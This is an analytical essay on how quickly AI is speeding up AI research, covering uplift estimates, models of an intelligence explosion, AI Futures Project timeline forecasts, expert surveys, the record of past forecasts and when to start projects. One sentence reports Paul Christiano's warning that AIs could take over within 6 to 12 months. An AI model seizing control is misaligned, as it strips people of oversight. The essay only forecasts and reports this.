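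The speedup can also be estimated from the amount of code written. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) supposes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. A formula like Cotra's then gives an uplift from coding agents of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which probably makes the estimate too high, since AI can easily write long-winded code. It also assumes that AI helps with nothing else, which makes the estimate too low.

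These measurements are much better evidence for an uplift of at least about 2 by the middle of 2026 than for one of 10. But Cotra's figure is for October, and by then Anthropic's staff were using better models than anyone outside the company had.

### AI working alone

An AI can make researchers faster and still depend on them for every important decision. The feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research becomes much stronger if AI can do whole research projects alone, because a company can run more copies of a model far more easily than it can hire people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet produce major advances in the core of model training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

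Outside studies also show limits. Trehan and Chopra (2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the models' judgment about ideas and how they carried the ideas out. Si and colleagues (2025), however, found that AI-generated proposals for AI research got high ratings compared with human ones, though a high rating doesn't show that an idea works. Both studies came out before Claude Mythos Preview, so they may understate what the best models can do now.

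People also have to check what the models produce. According to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. If people must review every claimed discovery in the same way, their time limits how many the company can use.

Models do much better when they have a number to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but have low success rates on complex debugging. There are also signs that models' judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, its 2025 models won 50% of the time and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

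These results don't contradict METR's assessment. A company can speed up a lot if its researchers choose the ideas and AI implements them in an hour instead of a day. But this speed-up depends on a supply of human ideas, and it shrinks if the good ones run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only from the low branches. The harvest rises sharply on the robot's first day, but people still have to climb for the remaining apples, so a projection from that day would overestimate later harvests.

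### Whether the loop accelerates or fades

A simple equation shows what the outcome depends on. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L research labour including AI, and E experiment compute. Suppose that

growth rate of A = k · L^0.5 · E^0.5 / A^β,

where k is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, ideas never get harder. If β is 1, then keeping A growing at the same rate requires research effort, L^0.5 · E^0.5, to double each time A doubles.

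Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company stops adding chips. Every time A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles too. E stays the same. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(0.5−β), and its behaviour depends on whether β is smaller or larger than one half. If the first doubling of A takes four months, the next ones go like this:

| β | What happens | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
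|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Growth accelerates | 1 month | 13 months |
| 0.5 | Growth stays steady | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1 | Growth fades | 16 months | 25 years |

In the first row, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 14 months. Economists call this an intelligence explosion. In reality something would stop it, but perhaps not before AI had far surpassed human researchers. In the last row, progress slows to a crawl even though AI has fully automated research. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, although I. J. Good, the mathematician who described one in 1965, thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause it.

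Past data suggest that new ideas quickly get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort at the leading labs and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year. In the equation, steady growth at those rates corresponds to a β of about 1, which is the fading case. But the example counted only the number of AI researchers, and better algorithms also make each one more capable. If that gain in capability is large enough, the loop can accelerate even when β is 1.

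Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how much AI must raise research productivity to produce what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress can speed up without more people or chips. They estimate that better algorithms have added about 7 points a year to the ECI while research effort tripled, so each point required roughly 15% more effort. If a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive, that gain covers the extra effort needed for the next point.

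As a rough check, they spread the reported fourfold uplift at Anthropic over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% a point. They consider even that very likely an overestimate. Reaching 15% a point would have taken an uplift of about 9. The employees' latest figure is 12, but labour is only one part of research effort. If it counts for half, an uplift of 12 multiplies total effort by √12, or about 3.5, which is well below 9. That gain is also spread over more than 16 points, because the models behind it score further above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

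So the loop was probably not self-sustaining in October 2026, even if AI had doubled the pace of progress. A weaker loop still speeds up research, but only while companies keep adding people and chips. The gain per point seems to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the same work, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and says that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

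Experiment compute may hold the loop back more than the equation suggests. With exponents of one half, a hundred times the labour always gives ten times the progress, however few chips there are. That is probably too optimistic, because a researcher with no spare chips can't test another idea, however quickly AI writes the code. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace experiment compute, using data from four labs between 2014 and 2024. Labour replaced compute easily in their baseline model, but a second model, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that labs need both together. If the second model is right, a shortage of chips would soon limit how much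 AI labour could speed up research.

Tasks that AI can't do have a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total compute to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of what it was, a gain of 1.8 times. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the gain to just under 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, in which gains come quickly and then level off, and they expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. It is easier to check whether a model runs faster on a chip than whether a new architecture is better.

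AI could also speed up AI research but improve models only on well-specified tasks. Models that are good at raising scores on such tasks may find algorithms that raise those scores further, and this can repeat without the models getting better at anything else. METR's estimate of a doubling applies only to well-specified tasks. The forecast about all intellectual tasks also depends on those gains carrying over to work that is harder to check. They may, particularly if faster research leads to a method that lets models learn from only a few examples, as people do.

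## Turning the trends into dates, and how past forecasts fared

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a target, decides what level of some indicator would show that AI had reached it, and extends the trend to that level. The forecaster then allows for errors in each step and for the chance that AI speeds up the research driving the trend.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give an example that uses only three numbers. They forecast the arrival of an Automated Coder (AC), AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. To do this they track coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds those programmers up. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they measure growth in the part above 1. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that uplift was 2, that the part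 above 1 was doubling every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so AC arrives in May 2028.

Changing one number at a time gives other dates:

| Change | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | May 2029 |
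| Uplift today is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| AC corresponds to an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The forecast depends far more on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well, than on the level that stands for AC. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR's repeat of its programming trial gave 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low. Raising the level for AC from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, even though that level seems the most speculative of the three guesses.

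### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's full model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), adds feedback and uncertainty. It has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from them, until it matches the top human researcher and counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, AI improves itself without human help, passing Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) on the way to superintelligence. The forecasters give a range for each assumption, run the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and use the spread of results as their forecast.

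The original version measured progress towards AC with METR's time horizons, and two assumptions could change its forecast by years. One was the horizon that AC requires. Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would need a horizon of 100 years. The longer horizon is 1,200 times the shorter one, a difference of about ten doublings, which would take three and a half years even at four months each. The other assumption was whether successive doublings get faster. With his December 2025 settings, assuming steady rather than accelerating doublings delayed AC by five years, to 2034, although steady doublings every four months would have brought it back to 2030.

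After AC, the speed of progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the median case under his colleague Eli Lifland's settings, each doubling of research speed from better taste alone took 20% longer than the one before, so progress from that source faded. In 38% of the runs, each doubling took less time than the one before.

The model is mostly about AI research. It also includes milestones for general ability, but the group calls the translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". Using the model's TED-AI date as a forecast about lawyers and historians means relying on that translation, which is the weakest part of the model.

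In August 2026 the group added two more ways to anchor AC, coding uplift and company revenue. All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This agreement is fairly weak evidence, since he chose the settings for all three and they feed into the same model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that the forecasters may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. The three authors reached quite different conclusions with the same model and evidence. Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland's median was January 2030, with a 90% chance by October 2070.

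### How the group's dates have moved

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. 2027 was their most likely single year, but many readers took it for the date by which the authors thought this would probably have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 17% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 11% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is the end of 2029.

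Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 when the story came out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the authors kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year the most likely, and because "it would be annoying to change".

When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported a dramatic retreat. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) argues that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the year the group had previously considered most likely with a new date based on medians, and mistook output based on Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by about two and a half years in nine months, which is still a large change.

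| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The delay in 2025 came mostly from fixes to the model. With Lifland's settings, the date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than AC, moved back by about five years. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can code unaided. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug had inflated the early speed-up. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and so did counting the chips that experiments need. Updated settings, mostly for time horizons, added the rest.

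New evidence then moved the dates earlier. METR's revised tasks and newly tested models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, according to *q1 2026 timelines update*. He also lowered the horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues used it to calculate that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, which put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given this less than a 4% chance. The new estimate was the main reason for their current forecast of SAR in 2027 and a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

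They reached this view using several methods. Linearly extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff's own reports of their productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from discarding every simulated future that doesn't match the 1.7 figure and using only the rest.

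That last method treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Someone who started from the model's 4% and thought METR's findings were ten times more likely if the speed-up was real would put its probability at only about 29%. The group could fairly reply that such a surprise should also make people trust the model less, but then it is odd to use the same model to work out what happens next. The simpler extrapolations are easier to defend, and they point to the second half of 2027 or to 2028.

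The authors also want the industry to pause, though they assume in their forecast that it won't. If someone gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 without a slowdown, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 40%.

The revisions don't show that these forecasters keep pushing back their predicted dates. Kokotajlo's median has stayed between 2027 and 2030 since November 2020, when it was ten years away. Lifland's has moved much further, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, mostly towards Kokotajlo's.

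### What other forecasters expect

The largest surveys are of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, compared with 2060 in the survey a year before. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the median was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. Sarma and colleagues say that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, people give different forecasts when asked how likely a milestone is by a given year than when asked by what year it will reach a given likelihood.

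The results also depend on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and the analysts have to fit a curve to them and then combine thousands of curves. If three people give chances of 90%, 20% and 10% for the same year, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073. These surveys show fairly clearly that researchers' expectations moved earlier after ChatGPT came out, but the exact years deserve little weight.

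The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which they thought 80% likely. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts make these dates look too late. When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Even at METR's slower, long-run doubling rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in mid-2027. The panel expected a horizon of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported one of 3.1 hours. Panellists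 may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, but it had not yet done so.

People inside AI companies expect much earlier dates. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he raised his estimate for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "Minimal AGI" he means roughly AI that can do the mental work people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years.

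METR's assessment also changed some outsiders' views. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

| Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | The same | 50% by 2047 |
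| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (published 2026) | AI solves an unsolved maths problem of Millennium Prize standard | 50% by about 2054 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | about 40% by 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | about 40% by 2047 |
| Metaculus and Manifold forecasting sites, December 2025 | AGI, combining several definitions | 50% by 2030 |
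| Sohl-Dickstein, August 2025 | AI beats the best humans at all intellectual tasks | August 2027 to August 2030 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | expected by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI, without a deliberate slowdown | 35 to 65% before 2028 |

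Large groups gave most of the later dates, and people who follow AI closely or build it gave most of the earlier ones. But the groups also answered first, before the results of late 2026, and that timing explains part of the gap.

### Why sceptics expect it later

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI. In Erdil's view, scores can keep rising quickly while most of the work of replacing people remains. This is the hardest objection to answer with another benchmark result, and Epoch AI later had trouble getting acceptable office work from the best models, which supports it.

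Learning is another weak point. An AI model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so it doesn't retain lessons from its mistakes as an employee usually does. Models also need far more examples than people do. Kokotajlo is unconvinced by most claims about the limits of current AI, but in December 2025 he called these two limitations "especially plausible". He thought AI might automate most AI research without overcoming them, and that the faster research would then produce the missing methods. This could well happen, but models would have to discover how to make AI learn on the job before they could learn that way themselves.

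FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who was asked about the bottlenecks in October 2025 and answered, "Actually making it work." Coding agents have improved so much since then that this objection is much weaker for programming, but it still applies to jobs in which nobody can tell quickly whether something works.

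Brendan Halstead, Lifland's co-author, raises the newer possibility that AI's judgement and reliability will improve more slowly than its technical skill. Weaknesses in both already make AI less useful to programmers, and they could then become the main obstacle and slow the growth of uplift. A company can't replace its researchers with AI that it has to watch constantly, even if the AI is technically skilled.

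### How past forecasts have fared

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had expected it to be a little faster than it was, and what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

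The biggest misses were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize standard in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the top score reached 94% that September.

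Todd blames two mistakes for his forecasts being too slow. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores can rise. Early on an S-curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

Superforecasters had made the same kind of error before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated progress on several language and maths benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated it most. Superforecasters usually expect the world to change slowly, which has worked well for them in politics but badly in AI.

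Forecasters who pay close attention to AI have done better. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most were junior AI professionals who had heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
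| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts erred in both directions, mostly by modest amounts. Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by a factor of nearly two, but they overestimated the change in public opinion, which had hardly moved.

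In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The top score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, rising from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%.

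The group later raised its estimate of the pace to 75%, and then to a range of 70 to 90%. Part of the spread comes from the averaging method. In the original grading, averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. Time horizons alone could score 66% or 104%, depending on whether they are compared with the line on the group's faulty published chart or the line its model should have produced. Even the lowest of these figures is a good result for a story that many readers dismissed as science fiction. But the group was grading the early chapters, in which AI gets better at coding and companies earn more money, and the most important claims come later.

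A different choice of forecasts makes the field look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks high-profile public predictions, and by September only one of the five it had settled was right. That one said AI would win a gold medal at the maths Olympiad. The four misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code that year. Five predictions are too few to give a reliable success rate. The site also marks a prediction that comes true late as wrong, whereas Todd asks how late it was. Todd's approach is more useful for planning a career, while the site's suits someone with a deadline next month.

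The predictions in Sohl-Dickstein's talk that are already due hold up well by either standard. He thought it quite likely that models would solve open problems in theoretical mathematics within six months. Whether they did depends on how minor a problem counts, but by October 2026 they had solved hundreds. As he expected, the labs have kept scaling up, and people are arguing about whether AGI has arrived. His good record so far is on easier questions, because his main forecast can't fail until August 2030 and even the early end of its range is nine months away.

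### What a good record on benchmarks is worth

Epoch AI compared the survey participants who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply by 2030 with those who expected this later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

Accurate benchmark forecasts support a predicted date only if the scores were less likely under views that predict other dates. If Lifland and Erdil can both expect a score of 40% on FrontierMath, that score gives no reason to prefer either forecaster's date. The record does count against the many people who expected benchmark scores to stall, but it can't show how long AI will take to go from high scores to outperforming the best humans at all intellectual tasks.

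Revenue is a better test of that step, because customers pay for work they find useful. AI Futures Project noted in December 2025 that the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year and were growing 4.1-fold annually, which would take them to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion by July 2026, and the same growth rate from there would bring the date forward to mid-2031. Every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off long before that point, and a forecaster needs a strong reason to think AI won't. But revenue has so far grown faster than projected, which suggests that AI is becoming more useful as well as more impressive.

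Old forecasts that now look good also call for caution, because dozens of people made predictions and we remember the ones that could still come true. Legg's date of 2028 and Ray Kurzweil's of 2029 are both more than 20 years old, and many people now think them plausible. But in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used much the same method as Kurzweil, comparing computers with the brain, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

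Company leaders have inside knowledge but also a motive to exaggerate, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire more easily. The *q1 2026 timelines update* argues that their confidence is still evidence, because if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. This is right, but the effect may be small. Suppose there is a 90% chance that leaders would say AGI is near if it is, and a 60% chance that they would say so if it isn't. Hearing them say it should then raise an estimate of the probability that AGI is near from 40% to 50%. Actions that cost them money, such as delaying a profitable model, would be stronger evidence than interviews.

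Independent groups have motives too. The AI Futures Project is campaigning for a pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. In 2025 it published later dates even though this embarrassed it, which is a good sign that the campaign isn't determining its forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, and note that the field has few forecasts with known outcomes to learn from.

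The agreement among forecasters in November 2026 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them were reacting to the same METR report. If METR's estimate of the speed-up is too high, those forecasts will all be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own progress. Still, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

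## When to start a project if AI will soon do it faster

Sohl-Dickstein warned his MIT audience that someone could spend two years making a lot of progress on a project, yet only have "barely managed to roughly keep up with the exponential". He said that anyone who waited two years to start could do the same project in three days. He concluded that researchers should choose targeted projects and work in fairly large groups so that they finish quickly. He admitted that this discourages open-ended exploration, which he called horrifying but probably true. He also judges a project by the impact it will have when he finishes it, rather than the impact it would have today.

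Taken literally, the warning is about saving labour. The person who starts now finishes in two years, and the person who waits finishes three days after that but avoids two years of work. Whether waiting can also lead to an earlier finish is an older question, and it has an exact answer under simple assumptions.

### The wait calculation

The idea appeared in fiction first. Centauri Dreams' *A Radium Age Take on the ‘Wait Equation’* (2022) describes Bernhard Kellermann's novel *The Tunnel*, in which crews spend 24 years digging a railway tunnel under the Atlantic. The train takes a day, compared with a week by liner, but hardly anyone wants to ride it because, by the time the tunnel is finished, aircraft can fly between New York and Berlin in less than a day.

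Astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when to start a large calculation in a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Someone with a fixed budget and a huge calculation might therefore finish sooner by waiting and then buying a better computer.

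Suppose a job takes time W at today's speed, and speed doubles every τ. Someone who waits for a time s, then starts and keeps the same tools to the end, finishes at

T = s + W·2^(−s/τ).

Each day of waiting costs a day but also shortens the job. The first day of waiting shortens it by W·ln 2/τ days, so waiting pays only if that is more than one day:

W > τ/ln 2 ≈ 1.44τ.

If speed doubles every 18 months, this threshold is 26 months. If it doubles every 7 months, the threshold is about 10 months. Writing c for the threshold, and setting the derivative of T to zero, gives the best wait and the earliest finish for a longer job:

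s = c·ln(W/c) and T = c·(1 + ln(W/c)).

If you wait the optimal time before starting, the job then takes exactly c, however long it would have taken at first. In one of Gottbrath and colleagues' examples, a calculation would take 41.2 months on today's computer. The best plan is to wait a year and then compute for 26 months, which finishes about three months sooner. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same reasoning to AI training and is the source of the nine-month limit on efficient runs.

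In *Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy (2006) asked when to leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, if a faster ship might overtake anyone who leaves too early. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his answer that, with growth of 1.4% a year, the best plan is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

The formula above gives almost the same numbers. With today's rockets the journey would take 12,000 years, according to Ethan Mollick's article *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* (One Useful Thing). If the 1.4% is growth in available energy, speed grows by about 0.7% a year, because speed rises with the square root of energy. The threshold is then 144 years, and the best wait is 144 × ln(12,000/144), or about 637 years.

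Kennedy's "incentive trap" is that a civilisation may keep putting off an interstellar journey because travellers always expect a later ship to overtake them. But the calculation doesn't justify endless delay. Kennedy (2013) points out in *The Wait Calculation* that a ship that leaves at the best time arrives before any ship that leaves earlier or later. Centauri Dreams also quotes his warning against delaying further in the hope of a breakthrough.

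The trap is harder to avoid if growth itself speeds up. For a 24-month job and a doubling time of 7 months, the best plan is to wait 8.7 months and then work for 10.1. But if the doubling time has fallen to 4 months by the planned start, the threshold for starting is only 5.8 months, so the best plan is then to wait another 3.2. A researcher who sees AI progress accelerate can have good reason to postpone the same project several times.

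### Adopting better tools along the way

Most researchers can switch to a new AI model in an afternoon, unlike a starship's crew, who can't fit a new engine halfway to Barnard's Star. A reader of Mollick's article pointed out that a team already at work brings its datasets, tests and understanding of the problem to each new model.

If speed keeps rising while the work goes on, the amount finished by time T is the area under an exponential curve, (τ/ln 2)·(2^(T/τ) − 1). Setting this equal to W gives

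T = τ·log₂(1 + W·ln 2/τ).

The table compares the plans for a doubling time of 7 months. All figures are in months.

| Work at today's speed | Finish if started now with today's tools | Finish after the best wait, with tools fixed at the start | Finish if started now with constant upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 (no wait) | 4.7 |
| 12 | 12 | 11.8 (wait 1.7) | 7.9 |
| 24 | 24 | 18.8 (wait 8.7) | 12.3 |
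| 48 | 48 | 25.8 (wait 15.7) | 17.7 |

With constant upgrades, waiting to start never makes a project finish sooner. Delaying the start by s moves the finish to τ·log₂(2^(s/τ) + W·ln 2/τ), which gets later as s grows. But waiting saves labour. A researcher who starts the 24-month job a year from now finishes it 17.5 months from now instead of 12.3, but works on it for only 5.5 months.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the researcher does during the year. Suppose they also have a project that AI can't speed up and that takes 12 months whenever they do it. Both projects are finished after 17.5 months if they do this one first, but after 24.3 months if they start with the 24-month job. If AI speeds up two projects equally, their order doesn't affect when both are done. For someone with plenty of ideas, the wait calculation therefore mostly helps decide which project to do first.

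Some projects can be only partly upgraded after they start. Sevilla and colleagues found that when chips and methods are improving and budgets are growing, the best length for a training run is 6.5 months if the developer can't change anything midway. In a case they added in 2026, the developer can add new chips during the run but must keep the original training method, and the best length rises to 10.2 months.

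Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds partial upgrades into a model of a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait. Let ρ be the share of later AI progress that a system installed today could use without an expensive rebuild. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to installing now if

P > ρ·(1 + d),

where P is the chance that installing later will be profitable, and d is the proportion by which running the system improves the company's own skill with AI. If P is 80% and d is 25%, this holds when ρ is below 64%. A pilot beats waiting whenever the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari is an investor, and the model is theory without data. It also leaves out competitors, who give companies a strong reason not to wait. AI developers themselves, according to *Empirical evidence against the longest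 training run*, mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late.

### A longer time horizon is not a faster researcher

The seven months in these examples is close to METR's long-run doubling time for time horizons, but METR's figure can't go straight into the formula because the horizon measures the length of tasks that models can complete, not how fast work gets done. When the horizon doubles from one hour to two, a researcher with a two-year project doesn't become twice as fast. The gain depends on how much of the project consists of tasks the model can now do and how long the researcher needs to check the results.

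If only a fraction a of the work speeds up, the threshold for waiting rises to τ/(a·ln 2), where τ is the doubling time. With half the work speeding up and a doubling time of 7 months, the threshold is 20 months instead of 10. Much of a scientist's work may not speed up. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), one expert objected that AI can't change how long peer reviewers and co-authors take to respond. Another recalled a project that spent 12 months on experiments that optimised the wrong thing, and suspected that an AI-run robotic lab could waste money faster than people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that even in AI research, goals are ambiguous and it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm has improved a model.

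The time horizon can also understate the change. Speed may rise slowly while AI helps with parts of a job, then jump when AI can do all of it. Going from two years to three days is a 240-fold gain, which would require speed to double every three months for two years. Anthropic's staff estimated that they were only about 4 times faster with AI in an April 2026 survey, and about 12 times faster in later informal polls. But Axiom Math's AI agents, directed by its staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, so a 240-fold gain is believable where AI can do nearly all of a project.

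Even if speed did double every three months, two years would be far too long to wait. The best plan for a two-year project would be to wait about seven and a half months, then start, and finish less than a year from now.

### The case for delaying engineering-heavy research

The AI safety researcher Daniel Paleka made a 2025 New Year's resolution not to work on a bigger project without a clear reason for doing it now. In *You should delay engineering heavy research*, he argues that AI is making code much less work to write but is improving more slowly at coming up with ideas. Safety researchers usually have more half-formed ideas than time, so he recommends leaving the ones that need a lot of programming as written plans until an AI agent can carry them out. The argument requires only that programming keeps getting faster, regardless of when AGI arrives.

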